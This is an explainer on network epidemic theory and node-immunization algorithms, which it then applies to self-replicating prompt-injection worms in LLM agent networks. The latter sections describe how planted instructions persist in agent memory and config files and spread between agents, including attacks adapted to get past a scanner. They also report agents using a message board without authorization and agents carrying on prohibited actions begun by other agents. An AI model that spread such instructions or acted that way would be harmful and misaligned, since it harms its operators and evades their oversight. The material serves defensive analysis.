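Van Mieghem and colleagues proved that finding the best set of links or nodes to remove is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. For nodes, the proof uses the fact that Λ₁ is zero only if no links remain. Anyone who could always find the best m nodes to remove could therefore tell whether a network contains N − m nodes with no links among them, which is a known NP-hard problem. *Spectral Methods for Immunization of Large Networks* (2017) gives a similar proof based on finding a set of nodes that touches every link.

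The proof for links uses the fact that, among all networks with N nodes and N − 1 links, a single chain has the smallest Λ₁. Removing links optimally until N − 1 remain would therefore solve another NP-hard problem, deciding whether the network contains a chain that visits every node once.

If the number of removals is fixed, one can in principle try every combination, but there are about 10^53 ways to choose ten nodes from a million.

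Choosing the best link to remove at each step does not always produce the best set. Van Mieghem and colleagues compared this step-by-step method with the optimal removal of three links on a million random ten-node graphs. The step-by-step method found all three optimal links in 51 per cent of the graphs and none of them in 6 per cent. Of eight simple rules for choosing a single link, the one based on the product fᵢfⱼ performed best in tests on graphs with 20 nodes.

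### NetShield

NetShield is a standard algorithm for choosing k nodes. *Network connectivity under a probabilistic node failure model* (2020) credits Tong and colleagues with formulating the problem NetShield addresses. The algorithm looks for a set with a high "shield value", which is the sum of 2fᵢfⱼ over all links that touch the set.

1. Compute Λ₁ and the principal eigenvector.
2. Score each node i by 2fᵢ times the sum of fⱼ over its neighbours. At the start, this equals 2Λ₁fᵢ².
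3. Select the node with the highest score, and stop counting it when scoring its neighbours.
4. Repeat step 3 until k nodes are selected.

The adjustment in step 3 tends to keep the algorithm from selecting nodes that are linked to one another, since their shared links can be deleted only once.

*Network node immunization* (Avena, Gaudillière and colleagues, 2026) gives a running time of order E + Nk for a network with E links. Adding a node never lowers a set's shield value, and each node adds less to a larger set. These two properties guarantee that step-by-step selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible shield value. The guarantee does not extend to the fall in Λ₁, because the shield value is only an upper limit on that fall.

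### GreedyWalk and PrimalDual

Saha and colleagues' algorithms do have a guarantee for Λ₁. They use closed walks, which start and end at the same node. The number of closed walks of length ℓ equals the sum of the ℓ-th powers of all the eigenvalues. For even ℓ, no term is negative, so a network with few closed walks must have a small Λ₁. Given a target T for Λ₁, GreedyWalk works as follows.

1. Choose an even length ℓ and count the closed walks of that length.
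2. If there are fewer than N·T^ℓ, stop.
3. Otherwise, delete the link that lies on the most closed walks relative to its cost, and count again.

When the algorithm stops, Λ₁ is below N^(1/ℓ)·T. For a million nodes, this bound is within 10 per cent of the target T if ℓ is about 150. In tests, Saha and colleagues got the best results with ℓ near 2 log N, which is about 28 for a million nodes if the logarithm is natural. At that value, the algorithm guarantees only that Λ₁ is below about 1.6T.

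With long enough walks, the total cost is at most of order ln N·ln k_max times the minimum. For a million nodes and a largest degree of 300, this factor is about 80, ignoring constants, so the guarantee is loose. A slower algorithm, PrimalDual, reduces the factor to order ln N. It gradually raises a charge on every closed walk and deletes a link when the charges on the walks through it add up to the link's cost.

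Ranking links by eigenvector entries or by degree has no such guarantee. Saha and colleagues constructed networks where following these rankings deletes of order N/T² times as many links as necessary. In their tests on random and real networks, GreedyWalk brought Λ₁ at least 10 to 20 per cent lower than the rankings did for the same share of links removed. A version that removes nodes also outperformed rankings by degree and eigenvector entry.

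They made GreedyWalk up to ten times faster by first deleting links until no node had T² or more contacts and the densest groups had thinned out. Any solution has to do both, because a large star or a dense core alone would keep Λ₁ above T.

### Two removals in a network of 100,000 nodes

Goltsev and colleagues simulated a network with γ = 4 in which removing a few nodes can have a large effect. Its two largest hubs, with 323 and 254 contacts, each have their own localized eigenvector.

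| Nodes removed | Λ₁ | 1/Λ₁ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 18.5 | 0.054 |
| hub with 323 contacts | about 16.4 | 0.061 |
| both hubs | about 15.3 | 0.065 |

Removing two of the 100,000 nodes thus raises the eigenvalue threshold by about a fifth. No other pair could raise it more, because removing m nodes can never bring Λ₁ below the original network's (m + 1)th largest eigenvalue.

The first hub holds about 46 per cent of the eigenvector's squared weight, so the formula for a single node predicts a fall of about 15.6. The actual fall is only 2.1, because the second hub's eigenvector becomes the principal one.

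After both removals, the principal eigenvector is spread over many nodes, and its eigenvalue depends mainly on ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩. Another hub with 200 contacts contributes only about 0.3 per cent of the sum of squared degrees. By a rough calculation, lowering ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ by a fifth would mean removing every node with more than about 30 contacts, which is nearly 1 per cent of the network.

The main objection to using Λ₁ as the target is that lowering it may barely change the epidemic threshold. Removing the same two hubs raises the heterogeneous mean-field threshold by only about 1 per cent. If Goltsev and colleagues are right that infection spreads widely only when a delocalized eigenvector becomes active, that happens at a λ of about 0.065 both before and after the removals, so immunizing the two hubs would prevent only small, local infections.

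### How many hubs to remove in larger networks

If hubs reinfect one another, removing a fixed number of them is not enough to make the SIS threshold positive. A power-law network with γ above 3 keeps the same degree distribution after losing its ten largest hubs, so its threshold still goes to zero as N grows. Removing every node above a fixed degree makes the threshold positive, according to Bhamidi and colleagues' criterion.

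The number of removals can still be small. Suppose that γ = 4, the smallest degree is 3 and λ = 0.1. By the tree formula, bringing Λ₁ below 10 requires removing all nodes with more than about 95 contacts, which is a few dozen per million. Removing them guarantees fast extinction. Under cumulative merging, only hubs with at least k_a contacts can help sustain one another, and k_a is between about 230 and 920 at this λ. Removing the one or two nodes per million with more than 230 contacts should then be enough, but this estimate depends on a scaling argument and an uncertain constant.

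Both calculations apply only because λ is below about 0.2, the value at which ordinary nodes in this example can spread the infection without hubs. Above that value, removing a few hubs cannot stop an epidemic.

### Hub-first and core-first removal on real networks

Pastor-Satorras and Castellano compared the two strategies on the networks with the clearest localization, DBpedia and a network of high-energy physicists. They simulated SIS before and after each removal.

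| Network | Removed | Share of links lost | Λ₁ | Effect on simulated SIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | largest hub | 3.7% | 716.3 to 563.6 | far fewer infected |
| DBpedia | core of 70 nodes | – | – | almost none |
| Physicists | largest hub | under 0.4% | 18.04, unchanged | almost none |
| Physicists | core of 19 nodes | 1.3% | 20.4% lower | noticeable but small |

Immunizing the wrong target achieved almost nothing in either network, which is a reason to compute the eigenvector before immunizing by degree. Immunizing the right target lowered Λ₁ by about a fifth in both networks, but the effect on the infection was very different. DBpedia's hub is linked to about 470,000 nodes, or 12 per cent of the network, so an eigenvector localized on its star still covers a large part of it. The physicists' core is only 0.3 per cent of its network, so the small effect there fits the localization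 objection.

Removing the whole core was probably also wasteful. A group of 19 people who are all linked to one another has a largest eigenvalue of 18, and removing any four lowers it to 14. This is below the value of about 14.4 for the rest of the network without the core.

### Avoiding repeated removals in one region

NetShield computes the eigenvector only once, so if the eigenvector is localized, the algorithm can keep selecting nodes in the same region even after a different region determines Λ₁. Avena and colleagues proposed K-shield to reduce this problem without increasing the order of the running time.

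K-shield repeatedly divides the network at random into trees, each with one root, so that all but k nodes are roots. The k remaining nodes in each division form a candidate set, and they tend to have many contacts and to be far apart. From these candidates, the algorithm picks the set with the best adjusted shield value and the set whose links have the largest total weight. It then computes how much removing each of these sets or NetShield's set would lower Λ₁, and removes the set that lowers it most.

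The table compares NetShield with the average result for the sets chosen by link weight, in 400 runs per case.

| Network | Nodes removed | Fall in Λ₁, NetShield | Fall in Λ₁, sets chosen by link weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five dense groups, 133 nodes | 13 | 2.7% | 11.9% |
| Five dense groups, 133 nodes | 33 | 7.5% | 27.2% |
| Enron email, about 180 nodes | 1 | 38.9% | 38.9% |
| Enron email, about 180 nodes | 5 | 38.9% | 60.5% |
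| Airports, about 8,000 nodes | 5 | 14.0% | 5.1% |

In the Enron network, NetShield's first removal had a large effect and the next four had no further effect. In the airport networks, NetShield was usually better when only a few nodes were removed. K-shield keeps NetShield's set as an option, so it never does worse than NetShield, but it does better mainly in weighted networks and networks with separate communities.

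A simpler remedy is to recompute the eigenvector after each removal, as Restrepo and colleagues did. Avena and colleagues reported that recomputing improves both algorithms significantly, though it takes on the order of kE operations if done after every node. They measured only Λ₁ and did not simulate infections, so their results do not show whether a larger fall in Λ₁ also means fewer cases.

### Immunizing against SIR

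For SIR, the aim is to lower ν, the largest eigenvalue of the non-backtracking matrix. By the estimate ν ≈ ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1, removing the two hubs in Goltsev and colleagues' network lowers ν by only about 1 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for Λ₁.

A node matters for ν if many long non-backtracking walks pass through it. If ε(i←j) is the entry of the leading non-backtracking eigenvector for the link from j to i, the number of long closed walks through i is proportional to

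(Σⱼ ε(i←j))² − Σⱼ ε(i←j)².

The second term removes walks that return to the neighbour they came from. A hub with 400 leaves and one other contact scores zero, because only one of its links leads to the rest of the network. Removing this hub would lower Λ₁ considerably but not change ν.

Morone and Makse's "collective influence" is a score that is faster to compute and uses only degrees. It multiplies kᵢ − 1 by the sum of kⱼ − 1 over all nodes j at a chosen distance from i. At distance 1, leaves add nothing to the sum, but a hub with 400 leaves and one other contact, which has 10 contacts, still scores 400 × 9 = 3,600. A node with 20 contacts that each have 10 scores 19 × 180 = 3,420, although it may be far more important for spreading SIR. Repeatedly deleting nodes with a single contact before computing the scores avoids this error.

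Under SIR, immunizing a hub with many leaves can be worthwhile even though it doesn't change the threshold, because it stops the hub from infecting its leaves.

### Faster recovery at chosen nodes

One can also make some nodes recover faster instead of removing them, for example by scanning some computers more often. Removing a node corresponds to giving it an infinite recovery rate. Qu, Hanjalic and Wang (2014), in *Heterogeneous Recovery Rates against SIS Epidemics in Directed Networks*, studied how to divide a fixed total recovery rate among the nodes.

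Suppose node i recovers at rate μᵢ and infection passes along each link at rate β. SIS infection dies out if the matrix with off-diagonal entries βaᵢⱼ and diagonal entries −μᵢ has a negative largest eigenvalue. If all nodes recover at the same rate, this condition holds when that rate exceeds βΛ₁.

On an undirected network, making recovery rates proportional to degree is more efficient. If μᵢ = βkᵢ, every row of the matrix sums to zero and its largest eigenvalue is zero, so slightly higher rates ensure extinction. An infected node then infects at most one contact on average before it recovers. The mean recovery rate needed is just above β⟨k⟩. No other allocation can ensure extinction in this way with a lower mean, because the entries of a symmetric matrix with only negative eigenvalues must sum to less than zero. In Goltsev and colleagues' network, the required mean falls from 18.5β to 10β,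 but the largest hub would have to recover at a rate of 323β. At β = 0.1 per day, that is about 32 times a day, which may be possible for a computer but not for a person.

Qu and colleagues simulated SIS on power-law networks of 1,000 nodes with γ = 2.5 and β = 1, setting each node's recovery rate μᵢ proportional to kᵢ^α. In undirected networks, the best exponent α was 1 when the mean recovery rate was between 2.75 and 4. It fell to 0.7 at a mean rate of 2 and to 0.3 at 1.5. When recovery is too slow overall to stop the epidemic, hubs are probably reinfected so quickly that raising their recovery rates further has little effect. Concentrating too much recovery on the hubs increased the number of infected nodes, because the other nodes then recovered too slowly.

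In these simulations, the eigenvalue was a good guide only when the mean recovery rate was high enough to nearly end the epidemic. At lower rates, the exponent that gave the smallest eigenvalue did not give the fewest infections. If an epidemic cannot be prevented, minimizing the infected fraction is therefore better than minimizing the eigenvalue.

In directed networks, nodes that are easy to infect do not always infect many others. When the two properties were unrelated and the mean recovery rate was 1.5, the best allocation of recovery rates depended strongly on the number of outgoing links (exponent 0.6) and hardly at all on the number of incoming links (0.1). At a mean rate of 2.5, both exponents were 0.5. So when resources are limited, faster recovery is most useful at nodes that can infect many others.

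## Which model fits an exploit stored in agent memory

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to process text and choose actions, which it carries out through tools such as file editing and messaging. Many agents save notes between tasks, and a malicious instruction hidden in those notes can make an agent send copies of it to other agents. Whether immunizing a node in a network of agents has a lasting effect depends on what the operator changes when removing the instruction, rather than on an immune system as in a human disease.

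Between 2024 and 2026, researchers built several self-copying attacks of this kind in simulations and closed test systems. They measured infection in detail but collected little data on what happens after an agent is cleaned, the stage at which SIS, SIR and SIRS differ. The choice of model therefore rests partly on indirect evidence.

### How an instruction persists and spreads

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, divide the process into five steps.

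1. An agent reads a message or document in which an attacker has placed the instruction.
2. The agent saves the instruction, or a paraphrase of it, in a file or memory.
3. The software later loads that file into the model's input, often on a schedule.
4. The agent includes a copy in a message or shared document.
5. Another agent reads the copy, and the cycle starts again.

They completed this cycle on three open-source agent platforms in a closed test environment. The infection passed along chains of three agents with no human action after the first message, and one chain crossed between platforms.

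*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes two earlier attacks, both from 2024. In *Agent Smith*, one manipulated image in a single agent's memory spread through pairwise chats to almost all of a simulated population of up to a million agents. In *Prompt Infection*, by Lee and Tiwari, each agent in a group passed an instruction to the next. According to Zha and Wang, that instruction did not persist between sessions, so the end of a session acted as a recovery. Attacks that save the instruction to a file remove this automatic recovery.

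### What cleaning does to an agent's state

| What the operator does | What happens to the agent | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the instruction and changes nothing else | susceptible again | SIS |
| Deletes it and applies a lasting fix | immune for good | SIR |
| Deletes it and applies a fix that fails after an update or against a new version | immune for a time, then susceptible | SIRS |
| Nothing | stays infected | infection without recovery |

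The recovery rate in λ is now the rate at which operators clean an infected agent. Without cleaning, λ is infinite and there is no threshold. The infection then reaches every agent that eventually reads a working copy.

The simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) come closest to this case. They model personal assistants that have private memories and cannot message one another, but whose users exchange files. The larger simulations had 30 assistants, three of which received an infected file at the start. Within 60 time steps, the infection reached 60 to 80 per cent of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna and 90 to 100 per cent of those on DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-OSS-120B.

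At first, each infected assistant infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, but this number fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. An SIR outbreak slows in the same way as immune nodes accumulate, so a falling reproduction number is not evidence that agents are recovering.

### The AgentWorm projection

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explicitly uses SIS. In an isolated test network, the researchers attacked agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source platform with more than 40,000 active installations. The attack made an agent copy the attacker's instruction into a configuration file that the agent loads at every start. A trial counted as successful if the instruction stayed in the file, ran after a restart and was sent to another agent. This happened in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials, ranging from 40 per cent with Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant of five language models, to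 84 per cent with Minimax-M2.5.

They then projected these success rates onto a population of 40,000 agents. In the projection, each infected agent meets five peers per interaction cycle, and operators clean each infected agent with a probability of 0.05 per cycle, which makes it susceptible again. Zhang and colleagues give a ratio of infection to recovery of 21 to 32, where anything above 1 sustains the infection. If s is the success rate, their formula is

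ln(1 + 5s)/(−ln(1 − 0.05)).

With s = 0.40, one infected agent becomes three after one cycle, which is a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or 1.10, per cycle. Converting the cleaning probability the same way gives a rate of 0.051. The ratio of the growth rate to the cleaning rate is 21 with s = 0.40 and 32 with s = 0.84. In the long run, the infected share is one minus the inverse of this ratio, or 95 per cent and 97 per cent respectively.

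The range therefore follows from the inputs, but the number of peers and the cleaning probability are assumptions. The result is a projection for a well-mixed population, and nobody has observed such an outbreak. Zhang and colleagues expect real spread to be slower, because other messages compete for an agent's attention, people may notice suspicious requests, and some operators change the default settings.

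At these rates, hubs would make little difference. Dividing the ratio by the five peers gives λ between 4.3 and 6.4. In a random network where every agent has five fixed contacts, even an SIR infection spreads widely once λ exceeds 1/3. Both models therefore predict that most agents become infected. In SIS about 95 per cent of them stay infected, while in SIR the outbreak ends.

Network structure matters more if cleaning is faster. Zhang and colleagues also projected that if operators clean half of all infected agents in every cycle, the long-run infected share is 37 to 58 per cent. In that case, λ is between about 0.3 and 0.5.

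Their definition of success also leaves out some agents that spread the infection. When they restricted which commands an agent could run, overall success fell to zero because the harmful command no longer ran. But the instruction stayed in the file in 75 per cent of trials and went out to another agent in 70 per cent. The formula predicts no epidemic with a success rate of zero, but using the 70 per cent rate instead gives a ratio of 29.

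Early growth does not show which model fits, because reinfection and immunity have little effect while almost all agents are still uninfected. Wang and Saxena's branching process covers only this period. In it, each infected agent causes k·p new infections on average, where k is the number of agents that read its messages and p is the chance that a reader both follows the instruction and passes it on. If p is 10.7 per cent, the lowest rate they cite for a current AI model, k·p is just above 1 with ten readers, and one infected agent has a 14 per cent chance of starting a lasting outbreak. With 20 readers, the chance is 85 per cent.

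### Whether cleaned agents can be infected again

Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 trials. The instruction was still in the configuration file at the end of every trial, so recovery depends on operators.

Zhang and colleagues' procedure provides indirect evidence that deletion alone leaves an agent as susceptible as before, which supports SIS for this case. They reset the whole test environment before every trial, which amounts to deleting the exploit without fixing the agent, and the same attacks repeatedly succeeded on the reset agents. These studies do not report a direct test, such as cleaning part of an infected network and counting how many agents were infected again.

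Reinfection in a real network also requires a remaining source. In the trials, the researchers supplied one each time. *Share-Borne AI Virus* argues that files in circulation can be that source, so resetting an assistant's memory does not end an outbreak. In one simulation, a single file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. Some lines of infection stopped for more than 20 steps, then resumed when another assistant read an old file. The main experiments did not include memory resets, but they show that files can remain infectious for a long time.

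### Whether fixes hold against new versions

SIR fits many classic computer worms, because repairing the bug they exploit makes a machine immune. Wang and Saxena argue that agent worms differ because they exploit an agent's ability to follow instructions in text. Agents need that ability to be useful, so no patch removes the weakness completely. Wang and Saxena cite tests in which attackers adapted their methods to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

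How long protection lasts depends on the kind of fix. The weakest is a written rule that warns the agent against such instructions. Zhang and colleagues tried three sets of rules based on advice from OpenClaw users, and the strictest lowered the success rate from 65 to 37 per cent. With five peers and a cleaning probability of 0.05, the ratio of infection to recovery would still be about 20. Such a rule makes each exposure less likely to infect the agent but gives no period of immunity, so SIS with a smaller λ describes it better than SIRS.

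SIRS fits agents protected by a filter that recognizes particular attacks. Hermes Agent, another agent platform, scans add-on packages before installing them. Its scanner blocked the original attack every time, but adapted versions got through, and the adapted attack succeeded in 57 per cent of trials. An agent that relies on this scanner is immune only until an adapted version reaches it.

The rate η at which immunity ends then depends partly on how quickly attackers can produce new versions. *Share-Borne AI Virus* gives a rough idea of the effort. Its automated search needed 4,002 test jobs to find an attack that spread reliably among assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers stopped a similar search against Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. More resistant models may therefore prolong immunity without making it permanent.

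Restrictions outside the language model can last longer because they do not depend on how an attacker words an instruction. OpenClaw's optional sandbox confines the agent's work to a temporary copy of its files and discards the changes when the session ends. With the sandbox on, the attacker's instruction did not persist in any of Zhang and colleagues' trials.

Zha and Wang designed a defence that tracks where text comes from. If untrusted text has entered a file, the software refuses to load that file into an agent that can still take risky actions, such as messaging other agents. An agent that has just read untrusted text from outside loses permission for such actions, unless the software makes an exception after a separate check. Zha and Wang proved that an instruction then cannot complete the cycle of being saved, reloaded and passed on. The proof has four conditions:

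- the software checks every relevant reading and every risky action,
- labels on untrusted files persist from one session to the next,
- the system can tell a verified clean starting state from outside content,
- the language model cannot remove a label itself.

The defence blocked all their attacks on the one platform where they tested it. While the conditions hold, SIR is the right model for a cleaned agent. If an update erases the labels, or an operator turns off a sandbox, the agent becomes susceptible again and SIRS applies.

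Few operators seem to use such protection. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could analyse had the sandbox switched on. Public files may not be representative, but these suggest that deleting an exploit usually leaves the agent vulnerable. SIS is therefore the better default for these agents, and SIR is appropriate only when the operator can show that a fix lasts.

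### When a memory reinfects its own agent

The choice of model also depends on what counts as a node. Ending a conversation removes the instruction from the model's current input but not from a saved file, so the next session loads it again. If the conversation and the file were separate nodes, they would keep reinfecting each other.

An agent can stay infected even if its memory keeps only the most recent text. New text normally displaces an old instruction, but *Zombie Agents* (2026) describes an attack that makes the agent renew the instruction at every step. The agent then stays infected without another agent reinfecting it.

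Treating an agent and its private memory as one node is simpler. The node recovers only when both are clean, so a restart alone is not a recovery. This affects λ because time is measured in mean recovery times. If an agent restarts every day but its operator takes a month on average to find the instruction, counting each restart as a recovery would make λ about 30 times too small.

A private memory has only one reader, so it cannot be a hub. A store shared by many agents can.

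### A shared store with 400 agents

Suppose 400 agents read from and write to one shared document store and have no other contact. The network is a star, with the store as the hub. Let λ be 0.3 in both directions, and suppose operators clean the store and the agents at the same average rate. Λ₁ is 20, so the mean-field threshold is 1/20 = 0.05, and λ is six times that.

In SIS, about λ/(1 + λ) of the agents (23 per cent, or 92 agents) are infected at any time while the store is infected. After operators clean the store, the chance that none of these agents writes the instruction back is 1.3^(−92), or about 3 in 100 billion. The formula of Cai and colleagues gives an infection lifetime of about 2 × 10^10 mean recovery times.

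In SIR, the outcome depends on where the infection starts. If it starts in the store, each agent has a 23 per cent chance of infection, and 92 are infected on average. The store is immune after cleaning and the agents have no other contacts, so the outbreak ends once operators have cleaned the infected agents. The number infected varies widely with how long the store stays infected. If cleaning happens at a constant rate, there is a 10 per cent chance that the store stays infected long enough to infect about half the agents. If the infection starts with a single agent, it usually spreads no further, but the average outbreak has about 22 infected agents.

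SIRS lies between these extremes. Lam and colleagues estimate that the lifetime is of order (λ²k)^η + ln k, where λ²k is 36 in this example.

| Model | Infected agents | Duration in mean recovery times |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | all 400 eventually | unlimited |
| SIS | about 92 at a time | about 2 × 10^10 |
| SIRS, immunity half as long as infection | about 83 at a time | order of 1,000 |
| SIRS, immunity as long as infection | about 75 at a time | tens |
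| SIRS, immunity five times as long as infection | about 43 at a time | less than ten |
| SIR, store infected at the start | about 92 in total | less than ten |

The SIRS durations omit constant factors, and the numbers of infected agents apply while the store remains infected.

The outcome depends much more on the store than on the agents. A lasting filter on the store ends the outbreak about as quickly as in the SIR model, even if operators only delete the instruction from the agents and leave them susceptible. Giving half the agents permanent immunity is far less effective, because about 46 of the other 200 are infected at a time and can keep reinfecting the store through roughly 200,000 cleanings. Without a filter, cleaning the store more often also has a limited effect. In a model with separate recovery rates for the hub and the leaves, operators would have to clean the store more than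 36 times as often as the agents to guarantee fast extinction.

A store can also contain many copies of the instruction, because dozens of agents may have written to it. The store has recovered only when no working copy is left, so deleting one infected document may leave it infected.

In a real case on this scale, OpenAI agents used a message board as a shared store, without authorization, before and during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation that counted about 1,200 participating agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack. As in the example, the agents could read from the board and write to it. But Wu and colleagues caution that the incident does not establish contagion, because agents may have found the board independently or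 through information they all received.

### Agents that read but do not write back

Agents can reinfect the hub only by writing back to the store. Suppose the 400 agents can read from the store but not write to it. The adjacency matrix then has nonzero entries only for links from the store to the agents. Multiplying any vector by this matrix makes the store's entry 0, and multiplying again makes the agents' entries 0, so the only eigenvalue is 0.

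If w agents can write back to the store, the largest eigenvalue is √w, no matter how many others can only read. The table gives a rough estimate, at λ = 0.3, of how many times operators must clean the store before the infection does not return.

| Agents that write back | Λ₁ | 1/Λ₁ | Cleanings of the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 0.05 | 3 × 10^10 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 0.07 | 200,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 400 |
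| 0 | 0 | none | 1 |

Zha and Wang's tests of permissions show the same difference on a small scale. An infected agent kept the instruction but could not pass it on when messaging was disabled, and could pass it on but did not keep it when file writing was disabled. Even without these restrictions, an infected agent can lose the ability to spread the instruction. In the smaller simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 98 per cent of assistants running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro adopted the attacker's goal, but only 71 per cent both adopted it and kept enough of the instruction to spread it. Counting every assistant that adopted the goal as able to write back would therefore overestimate Λ₁.

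Two of the three routes in *AgentWorm* also depended on a source that infected agents could not rewrite. In one, agents passed on a link to the attacker's web page. In the other, they recommended a software package that the attacker had published. Infected agents could not restore the page or package if someone took it down, so removing it should stop further spread by that route, although agents that had already saved the instruction would remain infected.

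On the third route, agents wrote out the instruction themselves. This gives every infected agent its own copy to pass on, but the language model rewords the instruction, which becomes vaguer with each repetition. In tests limited to five steps, chains on this route averaged 3.0 steps, compared with 4.1 for the web page and 4.8 for the package.

The gradual loss of wording also limits how far the SIS result applies to a shared store. Each time the instruction returns to the store, it has been copied again, and a lifetime of billions of recovery times is possible only if the last copy works as well as the first. This is realistic if agents copy files exactly, but doubtful if they summarize or rephrase them.

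An eigenvalue of 0 guarantees extinction only if operators eventually clean the store. A store that nobody cleans keeps infecting its readers even if none of them can write back. At λ = 0.3, about 92 of the 400 agents would be infected at any time while the store remained in use. The long-lived file in *Share-Borne AI Virus* worked similarly. Persistent infection around a file is therefore evidence of hub reinfection only if someone has cleaned the file and the instruction has returned.

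### Mutation, contagion and recovery

Wu and colleagues proposed an epidemic model for the broader problem of agents adopting unsafe strategies that other agents started. In the model, an agent is susceptible, exposed (it has received the strategy but not acted on it), infected or recovered. An infected agent can recover by correcting itself or by being isolated or reset by an operator. Recovered agents can become susceptible again, so the model is SIRS with an added exposed state.

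It also allows what Wu and colleagues call accidental mutation, in which an agent adopts an unsafe strategy without receiving it from another. If the probability of this is 1 in 10,000 per decision, the chance of at least one case in 10,000 independent decisions is 63 per cent. Infection therefore never disappears for good, unlike in SIS, and the threshold determines whether the outbreak from each new case stays small or spreads. A self-copying exploit behaves similarly if attackers keep introducing it.

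The experiments test only one part of the epidemic model, a single transfer to one agent. Wu and colleagues gave agents 20 tasks in a simulated work environment. On four model versions, agents carried out a prohibited action in 0 to 5 per cent of normal tasks. The figure rose to 40 to 95 per cent when they inherited an unfinished record in which another agent was about to take that action. This shows that an agent may readily continue an unsafe strategy that it would rarely start. Wu and colleagues did not observe a chain of infections or measure a recovery rate.

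Their threshold uses a matrix. Each entry is the average number of agents of one type that a single infected agent of another type infects. The infection can spread widely if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which they call R₀, is above 1. This threshold works for large groups of similar agents because a returning infection usually reaches a different member of the group.

R₀ can be misleading for a single shared store. In the example with 400 agents, the store infects agents at a total rate of 400 × 0.3 = 120 per recovery time, and each infected agent infects the store at a rate of 0.3. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is √(120 × 0.3) = 6, the same as λΛ₁. The matrix does not include what happens after recovery, so R₀ is 6 in all three models. The calculation counts the store's reinfection as a new case even if the store is immune, but in SIR the outbreak ends once the agents that the store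 infected have recovered.

### Measurements that would decide the model

The following measurements would replace most of the assumptions above.

| What to measure | What it would determine |
|---|---|
| How often agents cleaned without a fix become infected, compared with similar agents never infected before | equal rates support SIS |
| How often fixed agents become infected by the original instruction and by new versions, including after software updates | no infections support SIR, while a later rise supports SIRS and gives an estimate of η |
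| Time from infection to complete cleaning, separately for agents and shared stores | the recovery rates, and so λ |
| Which agents read from each store and which write working copies back | the directed contact network and Λ₁ |
| Whether copies still work after many rounds | whether a long SIS lifetime is realistic |
| How many infections have no earlier source in the network | the rate of new introductions or mutations |

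Building the contact network requires logs of what agents read and wrote, because the actual connections can differ from the intended ones. Wu and colleagues found that two supposedly separate test environments could exchange data through a shared default network. They distinguish such a possible path from a contact, which occurs only when an agent takes in what another has written.

Recovery also needs to be checked directly. When Wu and colleagues gave agents running on one DeepSeek model only part of an unsafe record, the agents never carried out the prohibited action in 60 trials, but they never completed the task safely either. They ran out of time in 22 trials, and the other 38 ended without a result. Counting only harmful actions would have made these agents appear to have recovered.

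For a shared store, the quickest test is to delete every copy of the exploit, leave the infected agents alone and record when a working copy returns. In the example, 92 infected agents each write the exploit back at a rate of 0.3 per recovery time, so the first copy should return after about 0.036 recovery times. If operators take a day on average to clean an agent, that is about 50 minutes. If the store has an effective filter, no working copy should return unless someone introduces a version the filter misses.
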